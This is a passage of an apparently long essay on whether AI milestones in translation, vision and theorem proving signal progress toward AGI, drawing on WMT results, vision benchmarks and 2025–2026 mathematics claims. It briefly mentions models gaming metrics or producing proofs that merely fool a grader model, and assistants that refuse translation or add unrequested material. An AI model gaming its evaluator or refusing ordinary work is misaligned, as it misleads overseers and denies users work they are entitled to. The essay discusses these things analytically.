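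Early systems followed rules that linguists wrote by hand. From around 1990, researchers instead used parallel text, meaning documents that exist in two languages, such as the proceedings of bilingual parliaments. A program counted which phrases tended to correspond and combined the likeliest ones. In the mid-2010s neural networks took over. A network of this kind reads the source text x and produces the translation one word (or piece of a word) at a time. The probability it gives to a whole translation y is

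p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make each word in a human translation more probable. A network that confuses playpens with fountain pens will give too little probability to the right word whenever the difference matters. Training therefore pushes it to use any context that separates the two, such as a mention of a child or a toy box, even though no one programs in the size of a playpen. This is close to Weaver's idea, with the contexts taken from millions of documents.

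A general language model trains on almost the same task. It predicts the next word of ordinary text, most of which nobody has translated. That text includes encyclopedias, novels and everyday discussions, so the model learns something like Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia as a by-product. It also learns enough of many languages to translate on request.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 all but one of the outside entries in the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used language models. Twenty-three entries used an existing model with further training, and eight relied only on prompting one. Eleven teams had the model write several translations and kept the one that agreed best with the others.

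None of this required a theory of meaning, so Davis could make much the same complaint about the lack of one today as he did in 2019. Translation therefore did little to meet Littman's condition that people first learn more about how AGI will work.

### The parity claim of 2018

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to machine and human translations. Their test set was about 2,000 news sentences. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, which they scored from 0 to 100. The machine's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translators.

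Two groups repeated the comparison that year using Microsoft's published translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk hired professional translators as raters and showed them a human and a machine version of either a single sentence or a whole article. On accuracy, the raters had no significant preference between the two versions of single sentences, but they preferred the human versions of whole articles. On fluency, they preferred the human version in both cases. Many of the machine's mistakes could not be seen in a single sentence. For example, if the same name is translated in two different ways in an article, each sentence can look fine by itself.

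Toral and colleagues examined where the sentences came from. Half of the Chinese test set was English news that someone had translated into Chinese, so the machine was translating it back into English. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose and keeps traces of its source language. The human translations were significantly better on text first written in Chinese, but the difference disappeared on the other half. Toral and colleagues also found that professional translators saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

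The verdict on the same Microsoft system changed from parity to a clear human lead. Only a much smaller claim survived, that the machine's isolated sentences were about as accurate as a professional's. A group that had used the original announcement as its trigger would have started work because of a false report.

### The 2025 competition

WMT has since adopted most of the corrections. In 2025 all the source texts were originally in the source language, raters saw each passage within its document, and the organisers picked news, speech and social media texts that they expected to be hard for machines to translate. Human raters judged 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, they marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100 (error span annotation). For the other two, a formula computed the score from the type and severity of the errors.

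Professional agencies supplied human translations for 15 pairs. In nine of them, at least one machine ranked significantly above the human. English to Korean was a tie. The human came first alone in the remaining five: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese into Chinese. A selection of the scores in Kocmi and colleagues gives an idea of the margins, though they can't be compared from one row to the next because the raters differed:

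| Language pair | Professional translator | Best machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
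| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The evidence that machines beat human translators has some weaknesses. One annotator rated all the Czech-to-German translations, and another rated all the English-to-Czech ones. Where several people rated the same passages, they sometimes agreed very little. The correlation between raters was 0.23 for Chinese, compared with 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. The human translations were also ordinary commissioned work, without the checking that goes into a published novel or a sworn legal document.

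A researcher with experience in translation rechecked one pair, English-Serbian, and found that the raters had overlooked words that don't exist and marked correct passages as wrong. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents, this time also marking passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Gemini still beat the human translator on errors and on overall score. The human was slightly ahead on natural phrasing, with about 4.2% of words in such passages against roughly 3.5% for Gemini. GemTrans, a middle-ranked system, had the most, at 5.7%, but also made many grammatical mistakes. So Gemini's lead in Serbian looks real, though it is more in accuracy than in style.

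Literary text received the highest scores of any kind of text, but this is weak evidence that a machine could translate a serious novel. The English source was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select hard ones. Raters who count errors may also give a high score to a translation that has lost the author's voice.

Many models had trouble with long documents. The organisers asked each general model to translate whole documents, and split the text into paragraphs when the model failed or lost the paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material without splitting and Gemini 95%, but Claude 4 managed 68% and the smallest Llama model 27%. Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors.

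Translations into small languages were worse. The Maasai translations were largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili, a language from a different family. The evaluation was probably flawed too, since the human translator also scored below 10 and the raters' agreement was only 0.17. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100 for that pair, although it came first in the automatic ranking.

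Machine translation is also weaker on specialised vocabulary. The organisers of a separate terminology task, WMT (2025), said that general translation between well-resourced languages was nearly human in quality, but that consistent use of terms in science, finance and law was far from solved.

### What has appeared since

The systems in that competition are now more than a year old. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a new rating method, found that machine translations scored higher than the human reference on accuracy. It also found that different rating methods rank the same systems differently, because any single score favours some qualities of a translation over others.

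Machine Translate's *WMT26* reproduces the programme of the Budapest conference, which lists the organisers' findings paper for 2026. Before the official human results, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the entries with an automatic metric. Translations that people had post-edited came first or second in every language pair that included them, with a mean rank of 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch had a mean rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table and behind general models such as GPT 5.5.

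If human raters agree with the automatic metrics, Bar-Hillel's advice about post-editors will still hold even though his argument for it no longer does. But automatic metrics are unreliable here. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower, possibly because its developers had trained it on similar metrics. Kim, Park and Kim leave the question to the human evaluation.

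Evaluators are also relying less on translations written from scratch as the standard of comparison. For its 2026 task on judging translation quality, WMT (2026) supplies references that are post-edited machine output or translations selected automatically. A milestone defined as "equal to a professional working alone" will become harder to check as fewer professionals work that way.

### A language with almost no text

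AI Impacts' task of translating a newly discovered language is a much harder test, because a machine can't rely on having read millions of sentences in that language. It has only one parallel document, though the task assumes that this document contains every word of the text to be translated. Another task on the list goes further, requiring a machine to translate speech after learning only from subtitled films.

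The closest real experiment is MTOB (Machine Translation from One Book), which Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It tests translation between English and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The researchers gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how much their short character sequences overlapped with those of a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

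A year later Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. To test whether models were learning the language from the book's grammatical explanations, as they appeared to be, Aycock and colleagues then separated the explanations from the example sentences. They found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The models had mostly learned from parallel text, as translation systems always do, but from far less of it.

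This is fairly encouraging for the 2016 task, since a Rosetta stone provides parallel text without a grammar. But MTOB gives the machine more help than the task allows and compares it with one learner, whereas AI Impacts asked for the level of a team of experts. Nobody seems to have completed the task as written. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new pairs from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi for the 2026 competition, which off
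er a somewhat easier test of the same ability.

### Davis's reading test

For short texts, language models have passed Davis's test of reading a basic narrative and answering questions about it. According to OpenAI's technical report (2023), GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which asks about what characters in a passage want and imply. That is well above the level of the 10-year-old reader Levesque had asked for. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Davis co-wrote, accepts that language models had solved the pronoun problems with more than 90% accuracy by 2019, but not that they had thereby acquired common sense.

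Machines could pass the test for a page before they could pass it for a novel, though Davis had only asked for basic text. Karpinska and colleagues (2024) asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of nearly identical statements about them, one true and one false. A model got credit only if it judged both correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 56%, while people who had read the books scored around 97%. Later models are much stronger, so GPT-4o's score is a poor guide to what they can do.

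If GPT-4 was the kind of machine reader these researchers had in mind, it arrived in March 2023. The jump past human ability that Cohen expected within months did not happen. Levesque's five-year period ends in 2028.

### How much the milestone was worth

Machines have met the easiest version of the milestone, AI Impacts' standard of translating as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The task covered most kinds of text and most popular languages, with Czech, Chinese and Arabic as hard examples. By 2025 machines had beaten professionals at translating into Czech and Chinese, and were within two points of a professional in Egyptian Arabic. They may well have passed an unskilled bilingual some years earlier.

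Machine translation reached expert level by about 2025 for everyday texts in perhaps a dozen widely spoken languages. The evidence doesn't show that it matches the best literary translators, can do legal work without a human check, or has reached expert level in most of the world's several thousand languages.

The achievement turned out to be weak evidence about AGI. Shy-hunyuan-MT has seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, and it ranked clearly above the professional translator in six of the 2025 pairs. Nobody thinks a model of that size is close to AGI. Expert translation was therefore likely to arrive whether AGI was near or far, and in the Bayesian example such a milestone hardly changes the probability. For the 2016 list, Grace (2016) asked in *Concrete AI tasks bleg* for tasks close to fairly narrow AI projects, because those are easier to forecast. Such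 tasks are good for testing forecasters, but a narrow project can succeed without bringing general intelligence any closer.

The method was more informative about AGI than the result. In 2018 the best machine translator was a network that could only translate. In 2025 it was usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that also wrote software and answered questions about chemistry. Translation scores alone would not have shown that one program could learn all this from predicting text.

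In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses translation as his example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translation system takes in a text, returns a text, and then stops. It may need to know a great deal about history, chemistry or human psychology to do this well, but Drexler argues that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals, so developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows. If he is right, the encyclopedic knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought translation required is not much of a warning sign, and safety triggers should be based on what people ask AI systems to do with their knowledge.

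The weak point in Drexler's argument is that most people who want a superb translation now get it from a general assistant, which can also browse the web and run programs if its owner allows it. Such a model doesn't always stick to the task, and one of the test sets on the 2026 programme, by Lisa Vasileva, checks whether language models refuse to translate a text or add material to it. A company could still build Drexler's bounded translator today from a small model like Shy-hunyuan-MT. But a group that is reassured by his argument would have to check that the system in use is actually bounded, which translation scores don't measure.

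## Human-level vision

Vision includes several abilities, and a machine can have one without the rest. For example, it can name the main object in a photograph but be unable to locate it. People also judge spatial relations (such as how many blocks are in a pile, including the hidden ones), follow events over time, and use what they see to guide their hands and feet. Uther's bedroom-cleaning robot would need nearly all of these abilities. But when researchers first announced that a machine had beaten people at a major vision test, the test only required naming things.

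### The human score that a machine beat in 2015

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. Starting in 2010, an annual competition used 1,000 of its categories, including letter openers and about 120 breeds of dog, with 1.2 million training images. Each image had one official label even if it showed several things, so a program could make five guesses. Its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

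*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network won by almost ten percentage points, and to 6.7% in 2014. When programs also had to locate the object by drawing a box around it, the best entry in 2014 was wrong on 25.3% of images.

The usual figure for human error, 5.1%, comes from one annotator, who practised beforehand, saw 13 example pictures for every category, and labelled 1,500 test images. A second annotator, who had practised less, labelled 258 images with an error of 12.0%. The first annotator's sample of 1,500 leaves a margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

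In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft then reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure. The 0.16-point lead was far too small to show that the machine was better even at this task. The team also warned that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. People mostly lost points by confusing similar species and breeds or by not knowing that a category existed, and neither mistake has much to do with eyesight.

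The labels were also unreliable. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

### Unfamiliar photographs

In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* by asking workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the background, rotation and camera angle. The 50,000 pictures include chairs on their sides and teapots seen from above. In the categories that the two datasets share, leading models' accuracy was 40–45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

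Part of that drop came from how the researchers ran the test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objected that they had shown the models images of whole cluttered rooms and asked them to name one object, which tests finding an object as well as recognising it. Cropping the images to the object recovered 20–30 points, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). But *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) calculated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain, and noted that nobody had yet measured how well people do on ObjectNet.

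*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) used a milder test that gave a fairer comparison with people. It collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Models allowed one guess per image were 11–14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, ImageNetV2, than on the old one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of this drop to the new set having more images with several valid labels.

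*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) had already allowed for this by accepting any valid label. It also allowed only one guess per image instead of five, because five guesses can make a task trivial. ImageNet has exactly five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognizes a turtle can name all five and always be right. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to telling ImageNet's categories apart, and got help from a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. Then they each labelled 2,000 images, half from each set.

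| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes (best model) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All the models lost 5 to 8 points on the new photographs, while no person's score changed by more than one point. The five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, contrary to what was concluded that year. By 2020 the best model had roughly caught up with the best person on the original set, partly because it was good at identifying animals. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best model scored 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one.

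Five people who wrote the paper themselves are a small and unusually motivated sample. Still, they are a better human baseline than one annotator.

### How a program passes without the ability

Training adjusts a network to make fewer mistakes on the training images, and any feature that correlates with the right label will help. If nine out of ten photographs of camels show sand, and photographs of other things rarely do, a network that detects sand will get most camels right without learning what a camel looks like. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

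The usual test can't reveal the shortcut, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and show camels on sand just as often. A network that relies on sand may score almost as well as one that relies on shape. The difference shows only when a camel appears somewhere unusual, such as a car park. ImageNet had many such regularities, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, traced some of them to how its creators collected the images and labels.

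Experiments that change one thing at a time support this explanation. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), replacing the background with plain grey made the strongest models more accurate but most models less accurate, so most had been using the background. *Objaverse* (2022) tested models on each object from 12 random angles. The models often recognised an object from at least one angle but did much worse on a typical angle, which suggests they had learned the views photographers prefer.

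Newer systems can take a different kind of shortcut. A multimodal model, which is a language model that takes in images as well as text, can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images.

### Puzzles for children

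Chen and colleagues wanted questions that need little language or knowledge, so they started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Their 388 puzzles involve things like following a tangled line, finding the odd one out or counting blocks. Sixteen adults did all of them, and the models ran at their highest reasoning setting. These are some of the scores from January 2026, in per cent:

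| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting blocks in a 3D pile | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Choosing the right view of a 3D object | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Predicting folded paper | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Solving a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Following lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All 388 puzzles | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

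Eighty children from one school, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, did a shorter version with only 20 puzzles. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four puzzles, so I would not rely on the exact age comparison.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn the picture into words and reason about the words. A description such as "the line curves left and goes down" doesn't specify which line to follow after a crossing. In one example, Gemini traced the lines from three pieces of rubbish to three bins and switched from one line to another where they crossed.

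*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this weakness. People look at a complicated picture many times, and each look depends on what they have just seen. A multimodal model usually receives the image once, as a fixed series of numerical codes, though it can shift its attention among the codes as it reasons. The test's 17 tasks use irregular shapes and paths that can't be captured in a short description. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. In three tasks that required listing what lies along a path, models usually went wrong within the first step or two and never got a whole path right.

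Claude Fable 5 scored much higher, at 50.6%, when it could write and run its own image-processing programs. It needed about 14 minutes per question, and the agents often accepted a program's output when a glance at the picture would have shown it was wrong. The test has only 85 questions, and its pictures were made with an image generator, so it measures particular visual operations more than everyday sight.

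The newest result is from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., November 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any of those above, on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. Astra scored highest of the eight models tested but solved only 65.6% of the questions, even though one correct answer in three attempts counted as solving a question. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences but only 27.5% of those about counting.

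### Questions about a film

Davis described his film test to AI Impacts in 2019 without saying how long the film should be or how many questions about it a program had to answer correctly. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process an hour of video and answer some questions about it, so machines have met the test under a generous interpretation.

They had not met it at a human level. HourVideo (Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of daily life between 20 minutes and two hours long. Human experts answered 85.0% of its five-option questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 37.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. *Movie Facts and Fibs* (Zaranis and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what Davis had in mind. It uses full-length films, and models must tell true statements from false ones about the characters' motives and the order and causes of events. The best models did much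 worse than people on this test too.

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so these results don't show whether a 2026 model can follow a film as well as an attentive viewer. A high score would also be weak evidence about vision unless the questions were about things that only the pictures show, because a model can learn a good deal of a film's plot from the dialogue.

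### Will the gaps close?

Many people would expect the next model or two to close these gaps, and they have some good evidence. ObjectNet was a very hard test in 2019, but by 2022 Google's CoCa, trained on billions of images, identified 82.7% of the objects correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe several older tests of basic perception as largely saturated. On HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.7% of the counting questions and 37.2% of the colour questions, and its successor, Astra, solved 27.5% and 65.4%. The top score on BabyVision has also risen. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% in June 2026, although that is the developer's own figure and still about 26 points below the adults' score.

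The newest tests also exaggerate the gap. Su and colleagues removed the questions that models could already answer reliably, so the scores don't measure how often a model fails at simple visual tasks in general. Removing easy questions also concentrates any mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 900 of the others. Dropping those 900 leaves 100 questions, 10% of which are faulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that models tend to get wrong, are mislabeled. HumanSightBench should have far fewer errors, because three people had to agree on each answer before the screening.

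I doubt that human-level vision is just a model or two away, because progress on one test carries over so unevenly to the next. Kimi K2.6 scored 68.5% on BabyVision but solved 13.0% of the counting questions on HumanSightBench. Perhaps those questions are harder. But developers can also train a model on puzzles like those in a published test (Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 of them for an experiment), which raises its score whether or not it sees better in general. Results on a new test with unfamiliar tasks that weren't chosen because models failed them would be better evidence than another record on an old test.

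Machines can name the main object in an ordinary photograph about as well as a trained person. A reasonable date for this narrow milestone is 2020, five years after the first claim that they had reached it. As of November 2026, they still lack human-level vision in the broader sense of understanding a scene as well as a person does, mainly because they are worse at counting, following lines and spatial reasoning.

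Both versions have worked poorly as triggers. The network that beat the human score in 2015 could only label pictures, so a group that took it as a sign of AGI would have responded to a false alarm. Cohen had expected general assistants to come only after researchers solved vision, but the assistants arrived while machines still had trouble counting blocks. A group that waited for the full milestone would still be waiting, and might get its signal too late.

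## Finding mathematical proofs

Producing a new theorem takes three kinds of work: choosing a statement worth proving, finding a proof, and checking it. Computers took over checking first. In the past two years they have also become very good at finding proofs, but people still dispute whether they can choose statements worth proving.

A mathematician writes the proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program called a proof assistant checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, says in the magazine Asterisk that proof assistants have existed for about 40 years. In 2005 researchers used one to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, by which any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Most mathematicians ignored proof assistants until recently, because turning a proof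 into code took much longer than writing it on paper.

In principle, a computer can find a proof by listing every sequence of one valid deduction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one ends in the desired statement. But if there are 10 possible deductions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step sequences.

### A dispute from 2013

In 2013 a writer on LessWrong with a background in pure mathematics argued that there had probably been no meaningful progress towards general AI, because no general-purpose program could prove a theorem that required ideas. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had just described a program of his that solved only very routine problems. The writer proposed proving the Sylow theorems as a test. These are basic results about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and their proofs are short but ingenious.

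One reader objected that this was like denying all progress until a huge task was nearly complete, and suggested intermediate milestones such as beating the world champion at Go or translating much better. The writer accepted that such milestones existed, but thought the important comparison was between what researchers understood and what they would need to understand to build AGI. They could know far more than they used to and still know very little of what they needed. Milestones already passed show how much progress the field has made, but nobody could say how much progress AGI would require in total.

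The participants also disagreed about when proof-finding would arrive. One expected mathematical ingenuity to be among the last abilities machines acquired before human-level AI, in which case its absence in 2013 was weak evidence of how far away AGI was. Another replied that evolution had shaped human brains for seeing and not for higher mathematics, so mathematics should be easier for machines than vision. The second prediction has held up better. By late 2026, companies were announcing machine solutions to famous open problems, while the best model on HumanSightBench still failed most of the counting questions.

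Another participant thought theorem provers had no good way to choose which step to try next, and that educated guesses might bring large advances within 10 or 20 years. He conceded that the guesses would have to be good. If a proof has 20 steps, a program that guesses each one correctly 90% of the time will need about 8 attempts on average to find the whole proof, compared with about 27,000 for a program that is right 60% of the time. Language models have since turned out to be good at guessing proof steps.

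The Sylow test is also unreliable for language models. Their training data includes many textbook proofs of the Sylow theorems, so a model that produces one may only be reproducing memorized text.

### How machines learn to find proofs

In a Lean-based system, a language model reads what the proof has established and what remains to be shown, then proposes a step. Lean runs the step and returns either an error or a new, preferably simpler, goal. Suppose the goal is to show that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca for all real numbers. The model might propose using the fact that (a − b)², (b − c)² and (c − a)² are never negative. Lean has a built-in procedure that can then finish the proof, because adding the three squares and halving the result gives the inequality. The model's one line supplies the idea for the proof. OpenAI's prover of early 2022 solved some Olympiad-style problems in much this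 way, and critics complained that Lean's procedure had done most of the proving.

Reinforcement learning then uses the result of Lean's check as a reward. The model attempts the same problem many times and gets 1 for each proof that Lean accepts and 0 for anything else. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. No human has to grade the proofs, so the model can practise on millions of problems. However, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt gets 0.

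AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. When a problem was too hard, it generated similar but easier ones, learned from those, and worked its way up. To give it enough practice material, a version of Google's Gemini model translated ordinary mathematics into Lean. As Asterisk explains, mistranslations did little harm, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still an example of valid reasoning.

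Other systems write their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They can use anything in their training data, including areas that Lean's library barely covers, but the reward is harder to compute. Developers can compare a final number with the known answer, but a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. They can also have another model grade the proof, but training may then produce proofs that merely fool the grader. In many recent results, a model finds a proof in prose and then formalises it, or translates it into Lean.

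Lean verifies only that the code proves the statement written in it, so a person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about.

### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 16% or more. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, Christiano said that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit (log₂ of 2) if an AI won gold, and that Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did in those four years.

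Christiano also said in advance, which people rarely do, that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. A silver or bronze would not have changed his estimate. He added that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in and provided little evidence about the nature of intelligence.

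In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the time limit, writing its proofs in prose and scoring 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its own. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

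He also gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, by which he usually meant number 6. Both models failed on number 6 in 2025, so that forecast was right. A contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem, and some years' problems suit machines better than others. A former contestant calculated that a program specialised in geometry and certain types of equation might have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving that year's hardest problem. A medal for such a program would have been very weak evidence about AGI, and it was more informative that general language models won it.

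By then a gold medal was also far less surprising than it would have been in 2022, because AlphaProof had missed gold by one point the year before. Anyone following Christiano's rule should therefore have made a large part of the update before the medal.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, warned against reading too much into the result. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

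### From test questions to open problems

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built the FrontierMath benchmark from problems well beyond contest level, with the hardest in Tier 4. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the technology outlet QbitAI (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (June 2026) says the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, though. A more important limitation is that FrontierMath checks answers, and a model can sometimes reach a correct answer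 without being able to prove it.

Unsolved problems are a better test of proof-finding, provided no one has already solved them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports a correction from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which is useful but takes a different skill from finding a proof.

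Models solved some open problems around that time, but Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that these were about as hard as an easy or medium-difficulty Olympiad problem. Epoch has since built another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from unanswered research questions.

AI systems quickly began solving harder problems in 2026. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of his other open problems. In early August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that, it said, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at its usual prices.

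These are the ten that Gowers assessed, and the famous ones are counterexamples. They are among the better-verified results, because OpenAI published Lean formalisations of them. But OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success at $2,000 each, so the success rate is unknown. Willison would also have liked to see the prompts.

### The claims of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the case simultaneously for some 88 hours, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*.

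The solution came with a Lean formalisation, which should have settled whether it was correct. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the code did not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has verified a different proof from the one people have been reading.

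There is also a dispute about whether the machine found the proof by itself. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, among the claims. This time there was some information about failures. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%, but it could be higher, because a family may answer several problems and OpenAI may have left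 out some less interesting successes. An OpenAI spokesperson said that nearly all the results came from one agent and one instruction, though some took several attempts.

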